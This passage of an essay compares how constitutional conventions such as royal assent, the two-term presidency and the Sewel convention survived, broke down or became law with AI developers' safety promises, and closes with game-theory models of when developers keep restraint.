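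Nick Barber made the opposing case in *Can Royal Assent Be Refused on the Advice of the Prime Minister?* (2013). He argued that when it is unclear what a convention requires, we should look to the reason for having it. The monarch acts on ministers' advice in other matters because that puts elected people in charge. Following advice to refuse assent, however, would let one person overturn the decision of an elected chamber, and a prime minister's veto would be no more democratic than a monarch's. Barber concluded that the monarch must assent whatever ministers advise. Mark Elliott, a Cambridge law professor, reached the same conclusion for a different reason in *Can the Government veto legislation by advising the Queen* (2019), published on Public Law for Everyone. He argued that advice is needed only when there is some question about what the monarch should do, and that there is no such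 question once both Houses have passed a bill.

Elliott and 20 other lawyers and academics also wrote to *The Times* that April, in a letter reprinted in Public Law for Everyone's *Royal Assent* (2019). They argued that advising the Queen to refuse assent would be unconstitutional and would drag her into the most divisive issue of the day. The Australian constitutional scholar Anne Twomey thought such advice would be "madness" from the government's point of view. In the University of Sydney's *Constitutional monarchy and royal assent for government bills* (2019), she pointed out that it would raise doubts about whether the government could carry on, and would probably hurt it at the next election.

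Finnis's plan also had a practical problem. Crampin (2019), in *Precedent for Delaying Royal Assent*, showed that the Clerk of the Crown sends bills to the monarch as an officer of Parliament, with a duty to act at the earliest opportunity. A precedent for delay from 1680 did not help Finnis either. Charles II wanted to stop a bill repealing a law against Puritans without being seen to refuse it, so he had it taken off the list of bills for assent. The Commons called this a "Great Violation" of the constitution, even though kings still openly refused bills at the time. Finnis replied to similar criticism that his opponents were confusing the machinery with the minister responsible for it.

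Barber and Elliott make the stronger argument about the convention's purpose, but Craig has more support than one might expect from the textbooks, as well as the precedent of 1708. Later precedents do not settle the disagreement, since no government after 1708 is known to have advised the monarch to refuse a bill from Westminster. Even officials have disagreed about whether ministers advise on assent at all. A reader commenting below Barber's post quoted the Clerk of the House of Commons, who said in 1954 that the Queen assents on ministers' advice. The reader also quoted Twomey's account of a letter drafted in 1972, from which officials deleted a reference to such advice after checking and finding that ministers gave none.

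The possible exceptions are just as untested. Twomey accepts that ministers may properly advise refusal if someone discovers a serious mistake in a bill. The legal blog Head of Legal argues that the monarch could refuse a bill abolishing general elections, and quotes the constitutional lawyer Rodney Brazier in support. Nearly everyone agrees that the monarch must assent to an ordinary bill that ministers support, but nobody is asking the monarch to refuse such a bill.

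The bill received assent on 8 April 2019, the day it finished its passage through Parliament, which ended the argument without settling it. In September a second bill to delay Brexit, which Boris Johnson called the "Surrender Act", became law against his government's wishes. PSA Parliaments took this as confirmation that the veto is a dead letter. That is a reasonable reading, but the only evidence is that two governments with a strong motive to have assent refused did not try. Later that month the Supreme Court held that Johnson's advice to suspend Parliament had been unlawful, and Twomey, writing for the Judicial Power Project, asked whether advice to refuse assent might now be unlawful too.

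### Refusals in other countries

People in comparable positions have refused assent, and their reasons and punishments varied widely. In Canada, the federal government appoints a lieutenant governor to represent the Crown in each province. In 1945 Bradford LePage, the lieutenant governor of Prince Edward Island, refused assent to a bill that would have relaxed the province's ban on alcohol. He suffered little for it, as he left office the same year. His successor assented to the bill, but the province's highest court later held that a bill was dead once a lieutenant governor had refused it. The island ended prohibition in 1948. The power to refuse assent remained in the Canadian constitution.

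In 1961 Frank Bastedo, the lieutenant governor of Saskatchewan, "reserved" a bill allowing the province to alter mineral contracts, which meant sending it to Ottawa for a decision. He doubted whether the bill was valid or in the public interest. The prime minister, John Diefenbaker, told the Canadian parliament that he had not known about it beforehand, and his government had the bill approved within a month. Bastedo embarrassed the people who had appointed him but stayed in his post. No lieutenant governor has reserved a bill since, although again nobody removed the power. John Bowen of Alberta had fared worse after reserving three bills in 1937, when the provincial government closed his official residence and took away his car and his secretary.

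King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a bill legalising abortion in 1990 because it went against his conscience. He and the government agreed to use the constitution's provision for a king who is unable to reign. The ministers declared him unable, took over his powers, and signed the bill themselves. Two days later Parliament restored him by 245 votes to none, with 93 abstentions. The law took effect, but Belgium did not change the monarch's formal role in approving laws, so the same problem could arise again.

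In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said that he would not approve a bill allowing euthanasia. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, responded with a constitutional amendment, and from March 2009 the Grand Duke only proclaimed laws and no longer approved them. Henri kept his throne and did not have to endorse the bill, but his office permanently lost the power to withhold approval.

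A Dutch reader commenting on Barber's post reported that governments in the Netherlands can have assent refused, and that textbooks list five cases in the twentieth century. Parliament's remedy is to vote the government out. If that is right, a parliamentary democracy can accept the ministerial veto that Barber finds undemocratic, provided everyone knows who is responsible for it. The UK government has a similar power over Scottish bills, but it is expressly granted by the Scotland Act 1998. The government used it in 2023 to stop a gender recognition bill from going for assent, as the UK Constitutional Law Association records.

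### What kept the British rule in place

The foreign cases weaken one of the usual explanations for the British record, which is that refusing assent is a yes-or-no act by a single person, so everyone would know at once what had happened and whom to blame. The same was true of LePage, Baudouin and Henri. Visibility does not stop someone who thinks refusing is worth the criticism. It may do more to push people towards quieter methods. Charles II had a bill removed from the list, George III put pressure on the Lords, and Finnis proposed a delay in the Lord Chancellor's office. An AI developer reluctant to break a published promise openly might also avoid it at an earlier stage, for instance when deciding how hard to test a model.

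The balance of loss and gain explains more. A British monarch who refused a bill would risk a throne that his family expects to keep for generations. He would gain at most a delay, because Parliament could pass the bill again or remove the power to refuse, so a monarch who cares only about results has little reason to refuse. LePage had much less to lose because he was near the end of his term. Baudouin had a great deal to lose, but he wanted to keep his conscience clear, which he could do even if the law passed. A monarch who cannot bear to sign a bill may refuse it whatever the consequences, but British monarchs have seldom faced such a bill, through either luck or the care of their ministers.

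The rule cannot have begun because of democracy, although people now justify it that way. Very few people could vote in 1708, and the veto had gone unused for over a century when Parliament widened the franchise in 1832. Democratic principle could also support a refusal, as in 1914, when Henson wanted one so that the voters could decide. Democracy does help explain why hardly anyone today would defend a king who refused a bill on his own judgment.

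None of these explanations can be tested properly on the British record alone, because a monarch who would sign any bill out of duty behaves the same way as one who would refuse a bill he truly hated but is never sent one. Thousands of routine assents are therefore very weak evidence of how strong the obligation is. Better evidence comes from cases in which someone with influence over assent wanted to use it, and there have been only a handful since 1708. George IV ran out of alternative ministers, a war and the suspension of the Act made signing easier for George V, and in 2019 it was ministers, not the Queen, who were tempted. A developer's record of keeping its promises is similarly weak evidence of how strongly it feels bound if it has rarely been tempted to break them.

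The rule may also have worked on occasions missing from the public record. Twomey (2020), in *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis*, notes that the governments of 2019 could have received private warnings not to advise refusal. Such warnings rarely become public, but the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull later revealed that the Governor-General had told him not to expect agreement if he asked to suspend parliament while his government was temporarily in a minority.

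## How other conventions broke down or became law

The royal assent convention has survived, but studying only conventions that survived would make unwritten rules seem stronger than they are. This section therefore covers six rules from Britain, Australia and the United States. Each once looked settled, but someone eventually had a strong enough reason to ignore it.

### Open violation and gradual reinterpretation

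American scholars usually speak of constitutional norms, a term that covers most of what British lawyers call conventions. *Codifying Constitutional Norms* (Gould, 2021) defines these norms as nonlegal principles that govern public officials, the structure of government and elections.

*How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) describes two ways a norm can lose its force. In "destruction", someone openly violates the norm and gets away with it, so that it ceases to exist, at least for a time. In "decomposition", people go on professing the norm while stretching it, each claiming to comply, until it does little to restrain anyone. Chafetz and Pozen place most real cases somewhere in between.

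Their best example of gradual reinterpretation is the filibuster, which lets a minority of US senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. For most of the Senate's history, senators regarded it as a last resort. By the early twenty-first century they used it routinely, yet members of both parties still condemned its "excessive" use. Over many years, many senators had changed what they counted as excessive, without any of them announcing that the old restraint was over.

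People can also reinterpret whom a norm covers. The norm that presidents' staff keep out of criminal investigations weakens if fewer officials count as "the White House". People can widen a norm's exceptions too, as Barack Obama did when he came to argue that unprecedented obstruction by Republicans in Congress justified stretching his powers.

Chafetz and Pozen think gradual reinterpretation is often a greater danger than open violation. A politician who flouts a norm attracts attention, has to justify himself and gives his opponents something to rally against, while one who reinterprets it denies that anything has changed. Their argument assumes fair elections, a strong press and power spread across several institutions, and they accept that flouting sometimes succeeds.

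A norm can also become law, usually after someone has broken it or seems about to. Institutions occasionally turn their own norms into written rules. In the early 1970s, during President Nixon's quarrels with the press, the US Justice Department wrote down its practice of issuing few subpoenas to journalists. Chafetz and Pozen suggest that it may have wanted to prevent stricter rules from Congress or the courts. AI companies might share that motive.

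"Constitutional hardball" is slightly different. Tushnet (2004) uses the phrase for moves that are almost certainly lawful but clash with shared assumptions about how politicians behave. The people who make them believe that defeat could set their cause back permanently. Pozen (2019) gives the example of Republicans in Colorado, Georgia and Texas who redrew electoral districts in the mid-2000s, although by custom states did this only at the start of a decade. He proposes moving the power to redraw districts from elected legislators to a neutral body.

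### The House of Lords and the 1909 budget

Before 1911 the House of Lords had the same legal power over bills as the Commons, but the legal writer Hilaire Barnett explains that by convention it left financial measures to the elected house. The peers tested this convention in 1860 by rejecting a bill to abolish the tax on paper. William Gladstone, then chancellor, responded the next year by putting all his tax proposals into a single bill, so that the Lords would have to accept all of them or leave the government without a budget.

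In 1909 David Lloyd George proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for pensions and battleships. The House of Lords, where Conservatives had a large majority, left the government without a budget by refusing his Finance Bill on 30 November, according to Hansard (1909), the official record of debates.

The peers' supporters denied that this broke any rule. One of them, reported in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Mr Asquith's Motion Carried* (1909), said the Commons had long ago conceded that the Lords could reject a finance bill, though not introduce or amend one. *The Times*, as reported in the Wanganui Chronicle's *Mr Asquith's Resolution* (1909), argued that the Lords had referred a mass of novel legislation, tacked on to a budget, to the voters, and had refused the year's money only incidentally.

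Prime Minister Asquith had the Commons declare the rejection a breach of the constitution. He accused the peers of ignoring "unwritten but time-honoured conventions", according to the Journal of Liberal History's *The Liberal government clears the decks for the first election of 1910*. He then asked the electorate for authority to "translate an ancient unwritten usage into an Act of Parliament", as quoted in The Spectator.

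The Liberals lost their overall majority in January 1910 but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords let the budget through that April. The government no longer thought that was enough, and had already put forward a resolution that the law should bar the Lords from rejecting money bills (Hansard, 1910). A second election followed in December. Facing a credible threat that the King would create enough new peers to outvote them, the Lords passed the Parliament Act in August 1911 by 131 votes to 114 (Hansard Society, *Two Houses go to war*).

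Under the Act, if the Lords do not pass a money bill unamended within a month, it goes for royal assent without their agreement. The Speaker of the Commons certifies which bills qualify, and no one can challenge the certificate in court. Parliament thus turned the convention into law without letting judges decide which bills it covers.

The peers had held up a budget for five months, and as a result they lost most of their legal power, much more than the convention had required them to give up. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, points out that the Act also replaced their veto over other bills with a power of delay.

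The Lords' rejection of the budget was hardball in Tushnet's sense, because nobody seriously doubted that it was lawful, and many peers thought the new taxes would begin the ruin of their class. It fits Chafetz and Pozen's distinction less neatly, because the peers argued by reinterpreting the convention, but the rejection left no budget in place, so nobody could treat it as normal.

### The third term

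George Washington retired after two terms, and later presidents came to regard two as the limit, although the Constitution did not then bar them from seeking more. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. His third election is the usual American example of openly breaking a convention, and Chafetz and Pozen note how often scholars return to it.

The two-term rule had been becoming less clear for decades before Franklin Roosevelt broke it. Ulysses Grant sought the Republican nomination in 1880, a little over three years after leaving office, which raised the question of whether the limit applied only to consecutive terms. Theodore Roosevelt had served one full term and most of William McKinley's after McKinley was assassinated, so when he ran again in 1912, people disagreed about whether the partial term counted. Grant lost the nomination and Roosevelt lost the election,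 so no one had to settle either question.

In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt had a message read to the Democratic convention saying that he had no wish to stay on and that delegates were free to choose anyone. They nominated him for a third term, despite the unwritten rule that presidents serve no more than two. France had fallen the month before. *Conventions of Agency Independence* (Vermeule, 2013) suggests that he may have run partly because of a belief that the rule did not apply during economic distress and the threat of war. Americans now remember 1940 as a violation of the rule, partly because of what they agreed about it afterwards. If that belief had prevailed, they might describe it as an exception.

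Voters did not punish Roosevelt for breaking the two-term tradition. His opponent, Wendell Willkie, warned that the tradition would be dead forever, and lost heavily. Congress responded after Roosevelt had died. Republicans won both houses in 1946, and the next year, with some Democratic support, they sent the states an amendment to bar anyone from being elected president more than twice. The states ratified it as the Twenty-second Amendment in 1951. It also settled the old argument about partial terms by allowing a president who has served more than two years of someone else's term to be elected only once.

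The Democrats of 1940 wanted to win, but they did not plan to abolish the two-term limit permanently, so their conduct only loosely counts as hardball. The Twenty-second Amendment supports Chafetz and Pozen's claim that open breaches provoke a reaction. It also shows how slow that reaction can be, since Roosevelt kept everything he gained from the breach and the amendment restrained only his successors.

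### Australia in 1975

When an Australian senator dies or resigns, the state parliament chooses a replacement. The 1949 election used proportional representation, which gave each party a share of a state's seats. From then on, state parliaments preserved those shares by choosing someone from the departed senator's party, although the constitution did not require it.

In February 1975 Gough Whitlam's Labor government appointed one of its senators, Lionel Murphy, to the High Court. Tom Lewis, the Liberal premier of New South Wales, argued that the practice of replacing a senator with someone from the same party applied only when the senator had died or fallen ill. The state parliament replaced Murphy with Cleaver Bunton, an independent mayor. In June a Labor senator from Queensland, Bertie Milliner, died, so even Lewis's narrower version of the rule required a Labor replacement. The Queensland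 premier, Joh Bjelke-Petersen, rejected the party's nominee anyway, and the state parliament chose Albert Field, a Labor member who openly opposed Whitlam.

Within seven months, one premier had claimed an exception and another had ignored the rule. Nobody can prove that Lewis's example emboldened Bjelke-Petersen, but it plainly did not deter him. Chafetz and Pozen warn similarly that a politician who flouts one norm may encourage allies to bend others.

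Bunton sided with the government over its budget. Field could not vote on it because a legal challenge to his eligibility kept him out of the chamber. His absence gave the opposition a one-vote advantage, which it used in October to delay the money the government needed to run the country. If a loyal Labor senator had held the seat, the vote to delay would probably have tied and failed. On 11 November the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, dismissed Whitlam, and the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, won the election that followed.

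These moves were lawful and control of the country was at stake, which makes 1975 the clearest example of hardball among the six cases. The breach succeeded completely, but in 1977 Fraser's own government asked voters to write the rule about vacancies into the constitution. About 73 per cent agreed, with majorities in all six states. Australians have approved only eight of 45 proposed amendments.

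Reciprocity helps explain why Fraser supported a rule whose breach had helped him. Both main parties had senators from states that the other side governed, so the next breach could harm either of them.

Australians did not codify the expectation, still disputed between the parties, that the Senate would not bring down a government by withholding its money. The new vacancy rule also had a gap, because the constitution did not require a state parliament to choose anybody. When Tasmania's parliament rejected Labor's nominee in 1987, the seat stayed empty until the next election.

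### The word "normally"

Under the Sewel convention of 1998, Westminster will not *normally* legislate on devolved matters without consent. For almost twenty years the word "normally" mattered little, because UK ministers asked the Scottish Parliament for consent well over a hundred times and nearly always got it, often because both governments found it convenient for Westminster to pass the law. In 2016 Parliament wrote the convention into the Scotland Act, including the word "normally", but the Supreme Court later declined to enforce the provision.

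Brexit tested the convention. In May 2018 the Scottish Parliament voted by 93 to 30 to refuse consent to the European Union (Withdrawal) Bill. It objected that the UK government might hold powers returning from the EU in devolved fields for years. The UK Parliament passed the bill anyway. UK ministers said they still respected the convention, but that leaving the EU was not a normal event.

That argument had some merit, since no country had left the EU before. But in January 2020 the legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast all refused consent to the bill carrying out the withdrawal agreement, and Westminster passed it within days, again arguing that the circumstances were exceptional. That December it passed the Internal Market Act, which governs trade between the parts of the UK, over Scottish and Welsh objections. The Act has no end date, so its effects will outlast any emergency.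 Westminster passed further Acts without consent in later years.

Chafetz and Pozen's account fits this case very well. Ministers never repudiated the convention, and nobody can say exactly when it ended. Instead, the list of exceptions grew, and the government that wanted to legislate also decided whether times were normal.

The Scottish Parliament had voted in public and the newspapers had reported it, but the change provoked little effective resistance because the injured parties had no means of retaliating. Westminster can amend the Scotland Act, and the Scottish Parliament has no comparable power over Westminster. A UK government also never has to worry that it will one day be in a Scottish government's position.

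Much of this would apply to an AI developer whose safety framework allows exceptions. The company writes the exception and decides when to use it, and the people the framework protects have no vote on either.

### A Commons vote before military action

British governments can lawfully go to war without asking Parliament. But in March 2003 Tony Blair let the Commons vote on the invasion of Iraq before it began, and won by 412 votes to 149. He had strong political reasons to share the responsibility, and a single vote was hardly enough to establish a convention.

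It took a few more years for people to believe there was a rule. In 2011 a minister told MPs that a convention had developed that the House should have a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. The government put this in its Cabinet Manual, a guide to how government works. The wording mentioned a debate but not a vote, and did not define an emergency.

In August 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to support the principle of military action against Syria after a chemical attack, and lost by 285 votes to 272. He told the House at once that he would act accordingly. This is the best evidence that the convention was real, because Cameron wanted to strike and had the legal power to, but held back. MPs voted in favour before Britain bombed the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014 and in Syria in 2015.

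Theresa May did not seek MPs' approval in April 2018 before Britain joined the United States and France in striking Syrian chemical weapons sites, although Parliament was about to return from its Easter break. She argued that the operation was limited, that delay would have made it less effective and that a debate would have revealed too much. All of this may have been true, but she also led a minority government and could have lost a vote, as David Cameron had over Syria in 2013.

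Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, called for a War Powers Act, and MPs debated whether they should have been consulted. No such Act followed, and Rishi Sunak ordered strikes in Yemen in January 2024 without a prior vote. Politicians may still feel obliged to consult MPs before sending a large ground force, because no government since 2003 has tried to send one without consulting them. For air strikes, the emergency exception has more or less replaced the rule.

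May had a lawful way to avoid a vote she might have lost, and she took it. Hardball is the wrong word for that, because a single night of strikes was hardly a fight for lasting power. The convention had lasted about fifteen years, whereas royal assent has had three centuries to become routine. Granting assent has also seldom hurt monarchs as visibly as holding a vote hurt Cameron in 2013.

### Independent agencies in the United States

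American presidents have generally not interfered with certain regulators, including the commissioners who police financial markets and competition. Congress passed statutes that let a president dismiss many of these officials only for specified faults. But Vermeule showed that the statutes do not explain the whole pattern. No law protects members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), yet presidents behaved as though one did. Lower courts assumed that the protection existed, and in 2010 the Supreme Court decided a case on the same assumption because both sides had agreed to it.

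Vermeule concluded that the independence of such agencies rested on convention, enforced by the fear of political retaliation and by officials' own sense of what was proper. For example, politicians and the public were furious when George W. Bush dismissed several federal prosecutors, even though he had the legal right to do so.

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law required him to show "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but he alleged none of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the power to remove them, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

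Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled what was left of that case. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it for him.

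Both sides appealed to long practice, but they relied on different periods. The majority cited a decision by the first Congress in 1789 and the conduct of early presidents. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed to 140 years in which Congress and presidents of both parties had set up protected commissions together, with almost no objections from presidents.

The ruling puts similar protections against removal in doubt at dozens of other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is the exception so far. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as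 narrow because it rested on Trump's failure to let the governor he tried to fire answer the charges against her.

The written law on the SEC hardly changed. Justice Gorsuch noted in a footnote that the agency never had formal protection from removal, and that this had generally not prevented it from being independent "until today". Its commissioners can no longer expect a president not to dismiss them, though if Vermeule is right, he could always have done so.

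Of the six rule-breakers, Trump came closest to denying that a valid rule existed. At least in March 2025, he was not playing constitutional hardball as Tushnet defines it, because a statute and a precedent on the same commission prohibited what he did. The Court later made it lawful.

The episode also counts against the more hopeful part of Chafetz and Pozen's argument. In 2018 they took comfort from the resistance to Trump's flouting of norms from courts, newspapers and campaign groups, though they warned that such resistance could fail. There was resistance this time too, including lawsuits from members of at least eight agencies, but it mostly failed.

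Congress cannot simply pass the protection again. The Congressional Research Service lists weaker substitutes, such as requiring a minimum number of commissioners for an agency to act, or more than a bare majority, so that at least one minority-party member would have to agree. Congress could also take back some of the agencies' powers, though Gorsuch doubted this would be easy because a president would probably veto the attempt.

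### Why some breaches led to laws

Politicians broke even clear conventions. Bjelke-Petersen broke a simple rule in a case that plainly fell under it, and Roosevelt broke one that every American politician knew. But clear rules were easier to restore in law, because the drafters of 1911, 1947 and 1977 had a fairly exact idea of what they wanted to bring back. By contrast, nobody has managed to define the kind of emergency that excuses a government from consulting MPs.

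Chafetz and Pozen would expect this pattern, in which open breaches lead to new laws and gradual ones do not. Another explanation fits about as well. The rules became law where someone could change the law and was likely to benefit. The Commons could overcome the Lords, the Republicans controlled Congress after 1946, and both Australian parties feared the next vacancy. Only Westminster could bind the UK government over Scottish consent or military action, and the government usually controls Westminster. Six cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

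Putting a convention in a statute does not necessarily save it either. The Scotland Act already included the convention that Westminster seeks the Scottish Parliament's consent on devolved matters when Westminster overrode it in 2018, and FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause had been law since 1914. The laws passed after a breach have lasted better, perhaps because their drafters had just seen how someone got round the old rule.

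The table below compares the six cases, which are famous because someone broke the rule. Conventions that politicians keep are rarely studied as much, so the comparison can suggest what causes a convention to fail or become law, but not how often either happens.

| Case | Clarity of the rule | Gain from breach | Retaliation | Codification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords reject the budget, 1909 | Clear that they could not amend it; disputed whether they could reject it | An election before the new taxes took effect | Severe: two elections and a threat to flood the House with new peers | 1911, going well beyond the convention |
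| Roosevelt's third term, 1940 | Clear for two full terms in a row; murky for partial or separated terms | Two more terms | None from voters; Congress acted after his death | 1951, by constitutional amendment |
| Australian Senate vacancies, 1975 | Clear | A one-vote advantage in a fight that brought down the government | Little: the side that gained won the next election | 1977, by referendum |
| Devolved consent, 2018 and 2020 | Weak, because of "normally" | Brexit laws without further concessions | Protests, with no means of punishing Westminster | 2016, before the breach, in words courts would not enforce |
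| Commons vote before military action, 2018 | Weak: a debate or a vote, with emergencies undefined | Speed, secrecy and no risk of defeat | Criticism and a debate afterwards | None |
| Independent US agencies, 2025 | Clear for the FTC; unwritten for the SEC | Control over regulators | Lawsuits, most of which failed | In statute for the FTC since 1914; struck down in 2026 |

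## Models and experiments on rules without an enforcer

The six cases don't show how much retaliation a rule needs to survive, because nobody can rerun 1909 or 1975 with a weaker response. Game theory can answer that question for simplified situations. A rule is self-enforcing if each party does best to keep it, given how the others will respond to a breach. Two small games show when this would be true of a promise among AI developers. In both, each developer chooses either restraint (taking an agreed precaution and accepting the delay) or racing (skipping the precaution). The payoffs are made up, so how the results change with the payoffs matters more than any single result.

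### Developers that would hold back if their rivals did

In the first game, two developers get 4 each if both show restraint and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. One developer's payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

A developer that trusts its rival to show restraint has no reason to cheat, because it gets 4 by showing restraint too and only 3 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it should also race, which gives it 2 instead of 0. Its choice therefore depends on p, the probability that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

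Philosophers call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone. Joint restraint is a coordination convention in the loose sense, because each developer prefers it if the other does the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's full definition also requires common knowledge of the arrangement, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. There must also be another regularity that could have served instead, as driving on the right could replace driving on the left.

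Joint racing isn't an alternative of that kind, because a developer that races would still prefer its rival to hold back (a payoff of 3 instead of 2). So joint restraint isn't a convention on Lewis's strict definition either. The philosopher Seumas Miller used the stag hunt to argue that Lewis should not have required an alternative. Miller's looser definition suits safety promises better, since developers make them because the alternative is worse.

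Restraint becomes harder to sustain as the number of rivals grows. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each will show restraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If one racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, the developer should race, even though it has good reason to trust each rival individually. With three rivals, the chance would be 0.73, and restraint would still make sense. With five, restraint would make sense only if each were at least about 92 per cent reliable. The rivals can do the same calculation, so if six developers each start out 90 per cent sure of each of the others, all six will race and their confidence will have been misplaced.

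This result assumes that a single racer ends the arrangement and that developers decide independently, and both assumptions may be too pessimistic. If the arrangement can survive one racer, it holds when at least four of the five hold back, which has a probability of 0.92. Real developers also don't decide independently. They read the same news and answer to some of the same governments, so they may all keep a promise or all drop it. If their choices moved together perfectly, the chance that all five held back would stay at 0.9.

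A developer can also make its promise conditional on its rivals' conduct, which removes the risk of ending up with 0. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, suggests that Anthropic could accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work if OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same, and compares this to arms control. Anthropic now makes some of its commitments similarly conditional on competitors. Such promises work only if each developer can tell whether the others have met the condition and they don't all wait for someone else to go first.

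### Developers that would cheat even on a restrained rival

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 and joint restraint is still worth 4. Joint racing is worth 1, and lone restraint is worth less. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers play it once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Neither assurance about the rival nor a conditional promise helps, because a developer gets its highest payoff by racing while the rival holds back.

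Repetition can change this. Let T, R and P be the payoffs from cheating, joint restraint and joint racing, respectively. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. A low δ can mean that the developer is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. Let q be the chance that the rival detects a breach. Assume the harshest response, permanent retaliation, in which a developer that detects a breach races for ever afterwards.

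A developer that always shows restraint gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats once gets T immediately. From the next round on it gets P for ever if the rival noticed, and R for ever if the rival did not. Cheating once is therefore worth

T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ).

Restraint holds if R/(1 − δ) is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

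δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

The right-hand side is the immediate gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the loss of future cooperation, reduced by impatience and by the chance of getting away with it. If one breach doesn't pay, a series of them doesn't either, because a cheat who escapes notice faces the same choice again in the next round. Solving for δ gives the smallest weight on the future that keeps the promise alive:

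δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)].

With R = 4 and P = 1, the required values are:

| Payoff from cheating | Rival always notices (q = 1) | Rival notices one breach in four (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| T = 7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A developer with a δ of 0.6 would keep the promise when cheating yields 5, even if its rival missed three breaches out of four. When cheating yields 7, it would keep the promise only if the rival noticed at least two breaches in three. A promise can therefore hold for years while there is little to gain from cheating, then fail when the gain grows, even if the developer's character and the monitoring stay the same.

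Royal assent is public, so q, the chance that a breach is detected in a given round, is 1. A developer that quietly tested a model less thoroughly than it had promised might face a q close to 0. Slow detection has much the same effect as unreliable detection. When q is 0.25, a rival needs four rounds on average to notice continuous cheating, or a year if each round lasts three months.

Permanent retaliation is also vulnerable to false alarms, which the inequality leaves out. If there is a 2 per cent chance in each round that one honest developer wrongly concludes the other has cheated, joint restraint has about an even chance of lasting 34 rounds. Milder strategies recover more easily. Under "tit-for-tat", a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous move. The economist Robert Sugden argues that tit-for-tat could arise as a convention among people who meet repeatedly,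 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The British parties' habit of leaving each other's ministerial papers alone could rest on something similar.

### Last rounds and decisive leads

All this works only if there are later rounds in which to retaliate. Suppose both developers know that round 20 is the last. Neither can lose anything later by racing in round 20, so both will race. Restraint in round 19 therefore earns no reward in round 20, so both race in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people often cooperate until near the end, and if the end date is uncertain, there is no known last round to reason back from, and the uncertainty only lowers δ. Still, the pressure to cheat should rise as the end approaches. Bradford LePage, for example, was about to leave office when he refused assent in Prince Edward Island.

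The inequality assumes that a developer caught cheating falls back to P, the payoff from racing on level terms. A developer that used the time before detection to build a decisive lead would get a higher payoff, W. Replacing P with W = 3 in the first example raises the required δ from 0.25 to 0.5 when detection is certain, and from 0.57 to 0.8 when q is 0.25. If W reaches 4, a developer that is caught does as well from then on as one that kept its promise, so no amount of patience or monitoring can sustain restraint.

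Elections usually protect politicians from this problem, because a party that gains from breaching a convention, as Malcolm Fraser's did in 1975, can lose power again. A developer with a large enough lead in AI might never have to worry about ending up in the weaker position.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a technology race in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe would hurt both sides. In the model, verifying each other's research slows the race while the technology is still in development, but adds instability near the end because one side could then break out. Monitoring could therefore work well for years and then fail when a breach would matter most.

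### A line that everyone can see

In both games, rivals do the punishing. Monarchs, governments and companies face a much larger group of possible enforcers. A company's staff, customers and investors, for example, can all leave. A large group has trouble acting together unless its members agree on when to act.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how people can coordinate without talking. Schelling asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone if the two could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person could guess that the other would think of the booth, even though it had no special merit as a meeting place. Options that stand out in this way became known as focal points, and Lewis drew on Schelling's work for his theory of convention.

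Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies who cannot negotiate may still both refrain from using poison gas, because "no gas" is a simple line. They would find it much harder to settle on "some gas", since they would have to guess the same quantity, targets and circumstances. A safety framework that forbids releasing models that pose unacceptable risk has the same difficulty, because each reader can draw the line in a different place.

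In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast applies this reasoning to citizens who want to restrain a ruler. In his model, the ruler can survive with the support of either of two groups, but not if both resist. A group loses something by resisting, and it fails if it resists alone. The ruler can therefore rob one group and leave the other in peace, or share the proceeds with it. The victims will not resist unless they expect help, and the other group has little reason to help them. Both groups would be safer if they always resisted together, but they may disagree about which of the ruler's acts deserve resistance.

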